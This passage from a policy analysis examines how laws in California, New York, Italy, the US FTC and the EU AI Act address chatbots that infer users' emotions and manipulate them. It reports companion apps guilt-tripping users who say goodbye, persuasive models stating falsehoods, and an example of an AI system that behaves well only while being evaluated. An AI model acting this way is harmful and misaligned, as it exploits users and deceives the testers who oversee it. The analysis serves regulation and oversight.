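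A more serious problem is that the version without measurements also lacked the instructions to infer a state and choose a tone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the bodily signals from the effect of those instructions. The chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies with sensing on and 92% with sensing off. Perhaps it persuaded people because it made more statements, which any chatbot could do without a sensor. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

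Google DeepMind ran a longer experiment on relationships instead of arguments. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of a personal questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. How much closer people grew to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect their willingness to share information and seek advice. Five days is short for a relationship. The researchers had also instructed all the versions not to heighten emotions, after a model did so in a pilot, and a company that wanted to deepen attachment might leave that instruction out.

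In the two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals written for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two. This gives companies a commercial reason to want more accurate inferences about people, even if the gains are uncertain.

### What a limit on reading emotions would change

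A law that only restricted the reading of emotions would not have stopped any of the manipulative farewells in the companion experiments or the fact-heavy arguments that beat the debaters, though it could have stopped the chatbot that used heart rates. On present evidence, such a law would remove one fairly uncertain source of influence and leave better-documented ones in place. It might still be worth having to protect privacy, or because larger experiments may show that bodily signals help chatbots influence people a great deal.

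Extending a ban on emotion recognition to everything a chatbot infers from words would forbid inferences that some users need. A chatbot should be able to recognise despair when a user writes that she can't see the point of going on. California and New York both require companion chatbots to have ways of dealing with suicidal users, which involves a kind of emotion inference that a general ban would forbid.

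### Companion laws in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition does not depend on biometric data. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

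This definition suits general-purpose models much better than the AI Act's does. The technology site Built In says it can include ChatGPT. Before the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might even cover a bank's financial wellness bot or an online "study buddy". Such breadth, which legislators later avoided in AB 1883, does less damage in SB 243 because its duties are light:

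- If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI.
- The operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.
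- From July 2027, the operator must report each year on its crisis referrals and protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

People who suffer an actual injury from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 1883, by contrast, gives workers no clear right to sue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of SB 243, describes the bill's aim as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". Yet none of the bill's duties restricts emotional appeals. If an adult says goodbye and the chatbot replies that it needs her, she has no claim under SB 243 if the operator has given the required notices. The law also does not stop the operator from inferring that she is lonely and using this to sell her a subscription. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to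 take reasonable steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that detects emotional signals in text as well as in voices, faces, gait and physiological signals. This definition is broader than the AI Act's, but the law hardly uses it. The law lists these algorithms as one of several technologies that an AI companion may use, and sets no limit on what they may infer.

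The definition of a companion is narrower than California's. A system must simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations to encourage further use, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator could argue that a chatbot that never asks such questions is not a companion, even if it repeatedly asks users to stay. The law also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which could help the makers of general assistants.

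Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The bill does not expressly give users a right to sue.

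Reminding people that they are talking to AI may prevent some delusions, but it does little to counter the tactics in the farewell experiments. Participants in those experiments knew they were talking to an AI companion and stayed anyway. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their minds more than those who believed it was human, though the belief may not have been the cause. A reminder every three hours will also rarely coincide with a goodbye.

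The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would regulate chatbots' replies themselves, at least for minors. The bill covers almost any generative AI system that people can talk to. Unless the operator has properly established that a user is an adult, the operator could not offer features that make emotional appeals, flatter the user, claim to have human emotions or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The chatbot also could not use personal information from a previous session. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

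This bill would forbid a chatbot from telling a child that it needs her. It might not forbid the chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to say, which was the most effective tactic but is not obviously an emotional appeal. The bill could also prevent some kindness. A chatbot could not ask a withdrawn teenager how he was feeling unless he raised the subject, or draw on what he had said the day before about his health. And the bill would leave adults unprotected, although the farewell experiments found that the tactics work on them.

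### Italy's fine and the FTC's inquiry

Regulators have also used general laws against companion apps. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It was concerned that an app affecting people's moods could put children and emotionally fragile users at greater risk. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the GDPR.

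The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had failed to check users' ages effectively. Hungary had fined Budapest Bank for similar failings, apart from the age checks, but Luka's fine was almost eight times as large. The GDPR applied even though Replika's users mostly type. None of the breaches concerned emotional pressure, so a companion app with a sound legal basis, a clear privacy notice and reliable age checks could avoid all three findings and still beg adults not to leave.

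In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, use what people tell the chatbots, and test for harm, particularly to children. The FTC can demand this information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders do not require any company to change its product. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

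The inquiry could still supply evidence that outside researchers lack. De Freitas and colleagues could show what the apps replied, but only the companies know whether they tested different farewells and chose the ones that kept users chatting longest. Internal records showing that a company did this would help the FTC argue that the practice was unfair. But the agency would have to look beyond the seven companies that received its first orders. They include the maker of Character.ai but not the makers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps that answered more than half of all goodbyes with emotional pressure.

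## The EU ban on manipulative AI

Two provisions of the AI Act might prohibit a chatbot from begging an adult not to leave, which California's and New York's companion laws allow. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025 and carry the same maximum fines as the ban on emotion recognition at work. Neither depends on biometric data, so a chatbot that only reads and writes text can breach them.

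### What an authority has to prove

Article 5(1)(a) sets out a chain of events, and there is no breach if any link is missing:

1. An AI system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
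4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The European Commission adds in its Guidelines on the prohibitions that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It also wants authorities to interpret every ban in Article 5 narrowly, because the bans interfere most with people's freedom and carry the highest fines. This is hard to reconcile with its request that authorities read "emotions" broadly in the workplace ban.

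The Act defines none of the three techniques, so the Commission explains them mainly through examples. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. A more futuristic example is a game played with a headset that detects brain activity. The game secretly trains players to reveal their bank details.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to undermine people's free choice, or objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A system might play background audio that makes people anxious, or tailor its messages to one person's vulnerabilities. Recital 29 of the Act also covers influence that people recognise but cannot resist, so a guilt trip could count as manipulation.

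Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as when a chatbot clones a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission also gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suppresses unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Such a system deceives its testers, and the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely. The ban usually does not cover a chatbot's ordinary factual errors if the provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

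### Whether anyone has to intend it

The ban in the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without being intended to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

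The Commission concludes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation or the harm. A model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people who reward them when rating its answers. In one example, a provider builds a chatbot to encourage healthy living, but it pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if those users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack. The provider's best protection is to have taken appropriate measures beforehand.

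This reading matters for capable AI systems, which may influence people in ways that no one chose. But companies could contest it, because in Article 5(1)(a) "effect" describes the distortion of behaviour, whereas "purposefully" describes the technique. A company could accept that its chatbot had distorted users' behaviour and still deny that the technique was purposeful. The Commission answers that a system can itself pursue implicit objectives, but the Court of Justice may disagree.

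The Commission also excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. Suppose a company trains a companion model by rewarding long conversations, and the model learns to prolong them with guilt trips. Even if the company never intended this, the training selected for it, so it would be odd to call the guilt trips incidental. The company would have a better case if the model pleaded with people to stay because a user had written it a clingy character. That case would weaken if the company received complaints and left the character online.

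### Where persuasion ends

Article 5(1)(a) does not apply to lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent influence that gives people relevant and accurate information and lets them evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits weaknesses and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Two of the Commission's examples involve reading emotions. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to support them better, is engaging in persuasion. A company that secretly infers customers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Both companies could use identical software, but the cases differ in whether customers know about it and whom it serves.

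Consent can also make a suspect technique acceptable. The Commission says, for example, that a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners understand this and freely agree.

The accuracy requirement could matter for chatbots that argue. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot that changes people's minds by confidently stating many falsehoods does not fit the Commission's description of persuasion. An authority would still need to show that the falsehoods were a deceptive technique rather than ordinary errors, and that they were likely to cause significant harm.

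### A companion that sells to lonely users

Suppose a woman has used a free companion app for several months. The app rates how lonely she seems from her messages. One Sunday she writes that nobody called on her birthday, and the rating jumps. The companion replies that it wishes she could hear its voice, then offers voice calls for €20 a month. She accepts. The company has never told users that it rates their loneliness or that it uses the rating to decide when to make offers.

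The workplace ban does not protect her, because she is at home. Nor does Article 50(3) entitle her to a notice about emotion recognition, because her typed words are not biometric data. An authority that wanted to use Article 5(1)(a) would face tasks of very different difficulty:

| What the authority must show | Difficulty | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | Fairly easy | Code that triggers the offer, instructions to the model, logs of when offers appeared |
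| The objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Fairly easy with internal records | Sales targets, staff messages, the results for which the company rewarded the model |
| Impaired ability to decide | Hard | What users knew, how often they cancelled soon afterwards, psychologists' evidence |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Hard without an experiment | Purchases by similar users who received the offer at random times |
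| Significant harm | Usually hardest | Spending compared with income, changes in sleep and social contact, medical evidence |

The technique closely resembles the Commission's example of secretly timing offers to emotions. If the company had no loneliness rating and trained a model to sell as many upgrades as possible, investigators would find no trigger in the code. They could instead open test accounts, send cheerful messages from some and lonely ones from others, and compare the offers.

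Whether the app impaired her ability to decide is more debatable. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding, among other things, the options and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. She lacked that understanding. The company would reply that she knew the price, could cancel at any time and got what she wanted, which was someone to talk to. It would count against the company if people who bought during lonely evenings cancelled the next morning three times as often as other buyers.

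Authorities normally judge impairment by the average member of the group that a system targets, much as they do for distortion under consumer law. The Commission allows them to consider a particular individual instead when the manipulation is so personalised that an average would be of little use. Individual assessment suits this case because of the loneliness rating.

As with the shopping app, the company's own experiments would be the best evidence that the timing changed people's decisions. Imagine that it divided its lonely users at random into two equal groups. Those in one group received the offer when their rating jumped, and 5% bought. Those in the other received it at a random time, and 2% bought. If the timing put nobody off, the share of buyers in the first group who bought because of it is:

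(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%

Nobody could say whether this woman was among the 60%. That may not matter, because the Commission requires only sufficient indication that the effect is likely, not that it has already happened. Without an experiment, an authority could compare sales to lonely users with sales to contented ones, but lonely people might want voice calls more at any time of day.

The case would probably depend on whether the harm was significant. The Commission suggests weighing the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, any cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected. A €20 subscription that she can cancel is a poor example of significant harm. The authority would have a much stronger example if she had spent most of her savings on upgrades, or stopped seeing her friends and become depressed.

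Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission presents this as the kind of psychological harm relevant to the ban. The second app falls outside the ban because it uses human-like design and affective computing to keep users engaged, but no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most real apps are probably somewhere between the two, and a user may move from engagement to dependency over a year without any change in the software.

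The company might also argue that the woman was lonely before she downloaded the app. The Commission accepts that a provider is not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in someone's private life. But this company built its software to detect loneliness and act on it, so it would struggle to argue that hers was unforeseeable.

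### Vulnerabilities that the Act lists

A violation of Article 5(1)(b) is easier to prove in some respects. An authority need not show that the system used a particular technique or impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the legislators assumed that the people the provision protects are less able to defend themselves. The authority must still show that the system exploited a listed vulnerability, had the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

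The Commission gives examples for each category:

- **Age:** a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, or a system that targets older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance.
- **Disability:** a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.
- **Social or economic situation:** an algorithm that finds people in severe financial difficulty through their postcodes and shows them advertisements for predatory loans.

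The Commission says that grievances and loneliness fall outside Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can experience them, though exploiting them may breach Article 5(1)(a). For Article 5(1)(b) to apply to the woman with the companion app, she would need to belong to a protected group, and the app would have to exploit a vulnerability that results from belonging to it. If she were 14, the Commission's example of a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children would fit her case quite well. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also place her in a protected group.

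The listed categories are mostly long-lasting, but emotion recognition is most useful for finding temporary vulnerabilities, such as an hour of grief or a bad evening after an argument. A company that targets these moments across the whole population falls outside the easier provision, so the authority must prove the longer chain of elements that the other provision requires.

### Whether the harm threshold is too high

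The Future of Privacy Forum says the threshold for both bans is high and has some highly subjective elements. For example, it says automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens, which is the test in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, without causing the significant harm that the AI Act requires. Changing someone's vote matters, but it is hard to say how the voter has been harmed.

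Another objection is that manipulation wrongs people even if it does them good. The Commission says that a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. This is very close to the secretly planted articles about calories, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum regard as manipulation despite the good result. Article 5 would allow such manipulation, at least by a chatbot.

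A practice that Article 5 permits may still be illegal under other laws. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that companies are unlikely to be able to rely on their "legitimate interests" under the GDPR for some of the practices that the Commission treats as permitted. The Commission also notes that consumer law does not require significant harm, so the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the more promising route in the case of the lonely woman's €20.

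The main defence of the harm threshold is that a lower one would catch ordinary advertising. Chocolate makers advertise on rainy afternoons because people want comfort, gyms advertise in January because people feel guilty, and charities show photographs of hungry children. If AI chose the timing and the pictures, each campaign might arguably use people's emotions to get a decision they would not otherwise have made. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Without the harm threshold, authorities and courts would have to decide which advertisements were legitimate, while companies faced fines of up to 7% of turnover.

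That is a good reason to keep a harm condition, but it does not justify the Commission's view that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. If 100,000 lonely people each pay €20 a month because of the app's timing, the company takes in €2 million a month, though perhaps none of them suffers significant harm individually. In the United States, the FTC can treat small losses to many people as a substantial injury. Article 5(1)(a) refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission lists scale among the relevant factors. A court could count the combined loss without endangering the chocolate maker, because an authority would still have to prove a manipulative technique and an impaired ability to decide.

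Nobody had tested these arguments in a case by early 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

### Bans that need no proof of harm

The workplace ban on emotion recognition is much easier to enforce than the ban on manipulative AI, because authorities need not prove that the software affected anyone. However, it applies only at work, so it does not protect an employee from emotion recognition in an app she uses on the train home.

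Violations of the EU's newest prohibitions are also easier to prove. The prohibitions cover AI systems that generate or alter intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed on them in May 2026 after an international outcry over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced of people without their consent (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). They became part of the Omnibus and apply from 2 December 2026.

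The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limit the ban on intimate material to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. They exclude cartoons, physically impossible bodies and changes that leave the exposure as it was, such as a new background. A company breaches the ban by marketing a system for making the forbidden material. It also does so by marketing a system for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards can include refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. A user breaches the ban only by making the forbidden material deliberately.

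Because legislators have already concluded that this material is seriously harmful, authorities do not have to prove the harm again for each victim. They can test an image generator with foreseeable requests and examine its safeguards. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an online guide, systems already on the market are not exempt, whereas most are exempt from the high-risk duties.

Manipulation is much harder to define in this way, because an inspector can see an image but not an effect on someone's judgement. The sentence "I need you" might make one user laugh and keep another up late. However, legislators could define particular tactics this way, because an inspector can see them too. An authority could cheaply repeat the audit in which De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to companion apps. Enforcing a ban on emotional appeals in response to a goodbye would require little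 more evidence than that. The ban would not cover a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say, unless legislators listed that tactic too.

### Manipulation as a risk of general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates the models that AI systems run on. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

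The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

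The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Under the code, long exchanges are a particular concern when people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. A campaign in which thousands of chatbots befriend voters before an election would fit this description. One app selling voice calls to lonely people probably would not, unless the same model made such tactics much more effective across a large population.

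A developer that signed the code must assess the risk of manipulation before releasing a model. It describes scenarios in which the model could enable manipulation, gathers existing research and incident reports, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer must also define levels of risk in advance, explain which it considers acceptable, and withhold or further safeguard a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

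This approach can deal with manipulation before it harms anyone. Its weakness is that developers largely choose their own thresholds. The AI Office can question a threshold, but the code contains no agreed figure for how persuasive a model may become.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Most developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

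As with the workplace ban, the AI Office enforces the bans on manipulation against most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, its inspectors may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the lonely woman's companion ran on its maker's own general-purpose model, the AI Office would handle the case. If a small company had rented the model from someone else, a national authority would normally handle the app, and the AI Office would supervise the model's developer.

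In either case the model's developer cannot leave the problem entirely to its customers. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, explain the system's limits and exclude prohibited uses in their terms. One sensible safeguard would be for the model to refuse instructions to time sales offers for when a user is distressed. That would not help if the app's own code chose the moment and the model only wrote a friendly message.

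### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company uses lower "alert thresholds" to decide when a model needs closer examination.

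Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was better at changing beliefs than material without generative AI. However, the model did not differ significantly from its predecessor and did not reach the alert threshold. Google has since released considerably stronger models, so this result no longer reflects what its AI can do.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's approach to testing. In the study, 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed what some people believed and did. But the results differed between topics and countries, and the model was not consistently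 more successful when it used more manipulative tactics.

That last finding complicates enforcement of Article 5(1)(a). An authority could count the guilt trips and false claims in a thousand of a chatbot's messages and still not know whether they had distorted anybody's decisions. A chatbot might also influence people strongly with few messages that look manipulative. Controlled experiments can measure the effect on decisions, but researchers cannot ethically ruin people's finances or health to test a model. They have to use small stakes and estimate what would happen with larger ones, so even with a very good test, whether a changed decision would lead to significant harm remains largely a matter of judgement.

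In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own safety framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It later signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation anyway.

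## A proposal to regulate inferences about the mind whatever data they use

An employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version of this case, software calculated the score from neural signals recorded by a wearable device. In the other, it used her writing and old online posts. Everything else is the same, including the score's accuracy, who reads it, the decision it is used for and how long the employer keeps it. The applicant has the same problem in both versions, but a law on neural data can help her only in the first.

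Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, argues that regulation should cover inferences about mental states, whatever data they use, and impose duties before anyone suffers harm. The proposal addresses a gap between two EU bans. The ban on manipulative AI requires proof that significant harm is at least likely, and, as the European Commission reads it, the workplace ban on emotion recognition covers only biometric data.

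Software can already draw this kind of inference from text, though not very well in the study that Horiuchi cites. Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personality traits from up to 200 of their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's self-reports, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation between people (0.29² ≈ 0.08). That is a very poor basis for rejecting an individual applicant. But both models are now old, and an employer might buy such a product whether or not it worked.

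### What brings a system under the scheme

Three conditions must all hold:

1. Technical processing produces or materially shapes a score, label, profile, alert or other representation, or someone has configured a system to do this.
2. Someone presents the representation, or treats it in practice, as evidence about how a person thinks, feels, pays attention, remembers, intends or decides, or about their psychological disposition.
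3. The representation concerns an identifiable person.

The scheme would apply even if the inference were wrong, and whatever the vendor called it. The shopping app in the earlier example would still be covered if it renamed its frustration score "purchase readiness". The scheme would also cover a supermarket that treats a count of a cashier's smiles as evidence of her mood. Software that predicts resignations would be covered too, because the second condition includes intentions. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers either of these last two cases.

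Horiuchi's proposal would not cover judgements that people make without software, recommendations based only on what someone chose or did, or research results that nobody can link to an individual. It would cover a spelling assistant only if someone turned its records into a personality profile, and a heart-rate reading only once software or its operator interpreted it as anxiety.

### Duties before, during and after the inference

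The scheme regulates three stages, and the duties accumulate from one to the next.

The first stage covers how a system elicits and collects data. Suppose a chatbot conducts job interviews and steers the conversation so that applicants reveal signs of depression. Its operator would have to give notice and show restraint before the software had scored anyone. The second stage is the inference. Whoever holds the score must limit who sees it, limit how long to keep it, and let the person challenge it. The third stage is the use of the inference, such as rejecting the applicant or adjusting a sales pitch to her.

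Complying with the rules at one stage cannot make up for breaking them at another. If an applicant consents to the use of her score, for example, that does not excuse using a chatbot to secretly draw the answers out of her. The Illinois biometric law, by contrast, mostly regulates the first stage.

Companies would also have to record how they obtained an inference, including what task people performed, how the system was adjusted to them and whether they cooperated. Horiuchi calls this record "interactional provenance". A reviewer could use it to see, for example, that a vendor had calibrated its software on patients in a clinic and then sold it for hiring.

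The developer of a general-purpose model would have to document the model's limits but would not have to validate every use its customers invent. It would have greater duties if it marketed the model for inferring mental states or knew of a specific use of that kind. The employer would have to show that the score was valid for its own applicants.

Horiuchi distinguishes harm caused by wrong inferences from harm caused by correct ones. These correspond to the two grounds for regulation described earlier, error and exploitation. The scheme has one set of duties on validity and another on intrusion and power, and either kind of harm can call for both sets. Meeting one set does not make up for failing the other, as when an accurate inference is made in secret or a test with strict privacy controls measures nothing.

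### Seven questions applied to one applicant

The answers to seven questions determine how strict the duties are. Two further definitions determine whether some practices are presumptively prohibited. A "core attribute" is a characteristic such as mental health, religious or political commitment, intention, or a personality trait that exposes a vulnerability. "Personalised manipulation" means adapting a system to impair someone's reflective choice by exploiting an inferred weakness.

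The table applies the questions to the applicant whose score comes from her writing, on the assumption that the employer told her about the software beforehand and offered an ordinary interview as an alternative.

| Question | Effect of a "yes" | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system meet the three conditions? | The scheme applies | Yes |
| Does it intervene in a closed loop without consent? | Presumptive prohibition | No, because a person makes the decision |
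| Is any stage hidden from the person? | Can contribute to a prohibition | No |
| Does the inference feed into a major decision, for example on work, education, credit or health care? | Tier 3; can contribute to a prohibition | Yes |
| Would refusal cause substantial disadvantage, with no equivalent alternative? | Tier 3; can contribute to a prohibition | No |
| Is there a special risk, such as an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring or a vulnerable person? | At least Tier 2 | Perhaps, but the case is already in Tier 3 |
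| Could the system's intervention cause a serious error that is hard to reverse? | At least Tier 3 | No, because it only produces a score |

The applicant's case falls in Tier 3. The neural version does too, but the employer has extra duties within that tier if the sensor is invasive or otherwise adds a risk of its own.

Tier 1 sets the minimum requirements for everything the scheme covers. A typical example is an app that helps someone reflect on their moods and keeps the data on their phone. The provider must explain what the app infers and how uncertain the result is, let the user delete the data, and not share it by default. Tier 2 would cover continuous mood tracking in a voluntary health programme. It adds requirements for explicit permission that the user can renew or withdraw, tests on different groups of people, and a way to pause the system.

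In Tier 3, the employer must validate the score for hiring, submit to independent review, tell the applicant what part the score plays in the decision, and give a human reviewer real authority to disregard it. Where feasible, the employer must also offer an equivalent way to apply that doesn't involve the inference. A works council, regulator or similar body must be able to look for patterns across all applicants that no individual complaint would reveal.

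The result changes if the employer scores her old posts without telling her. Emotional instability is probably a core attribute, and secretly inferring a core attribute for use in a major decision is presumptively prohibited. The inference is also presumptively prohibited if she knows about the software but would lose her chance of an important job by refusing it. Horiuchi's table places the matched pair in Tier 3 without mentioning secrecy or refusal. Applicants can rarely refuse an assessment without losing their chance of the job, so much of the hiring software that scores core attributes could be presumptively prohibited unless employers offered an alternative.

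The scheme also presumptively prohibits some closed-loop interventions without consent. In a closed loop, a system infers someone's state and uses the result to choose or change an intervention, with no independent human decision in between. For example, an implant might alter a patient's brain stimulation according to her inferred mood without valid authorisation. The prohibition applies only to interventions that can override or redirect something important, such as bodily movement, medical treatment or a consequential choice, so it doesn't cover changes to an app's wording or layout.

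Anyone who wants an exception to a prohibition must prove, among other things, that the law allows it, that it is necessary and that no less restrictive method would work.

### The lonely user again

The scheme would treat the companion app that sells voice calls to lonely users differently from how the AI Act does. The app secretly rates a woman's loneliness and times its offer accordingly. If her long-term loneliness counts as a core attribute and the company designed the timing to impair her judgement, the practice would be presumptively prohibited. An authority would not have to show that losing €20 a month was a significant harm.

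It would still have to prove what the company designed the timing to do. And if the company told her about the rating and she could easily use another app, the prohibition could no longer be justified by secrecy or dependence.

The scheme also wouldn't stop most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found, because they don't depend on an inference about the user's mind.

### Laws that depend on where the data come from

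Horiuchi compares the scheme with three laws that protect neural data.

California's legislature added such data to the sensitive information protected by the state's consumer privacy law in 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers information generated by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, provided that it is "not inferred from nonneural information". The applicant's brain signals would qualify, but her posts would not. The score calculated from her brain signals is less certain, because the definition concerns measurements and does not clearly extend to conclusions. A later California bill on neural data from brain-computer interfaces failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*. (AB 1883, the state's workplace law, bans AI surveillance tools that collect employees' neural data, but it also bans inferring their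 emotions from other data.)

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) includes neural data in "biological data", a category of sensitive data limited to data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. An employer that measures an applicant's brain activity to judge her temperament already knows who she is, so Colorado's law might not protect her in either version of the case.

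In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that legislation on the use of science and technology in people especially protect brain activity and information from it. Five senators, including Guido Girardi, had proposed the amendment in October 2020 to protect the mind from misuse of neurotechnology, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024).

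Girardi later brought the case that tested it. He had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that recorded his brain's electrical activity. His free licence gave him no access to his own recordings but let the company keep them and share them with others. The Supreme Court ruled for him in August 2023. *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), an essay in The Transmitter by José M. Muñoz, who had contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, describes the ruling as the first of its kind against a consumer neurotechnology company.

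Besides the special status of brain data, the court relied on ordinary rules about personal data, which would apply equally to a company that kept someone's diary. According to La Ley al Día (2023), a Chilean legal publication, it cited rules on taking care of personal data and on deleting or blocking it, because Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed an account.

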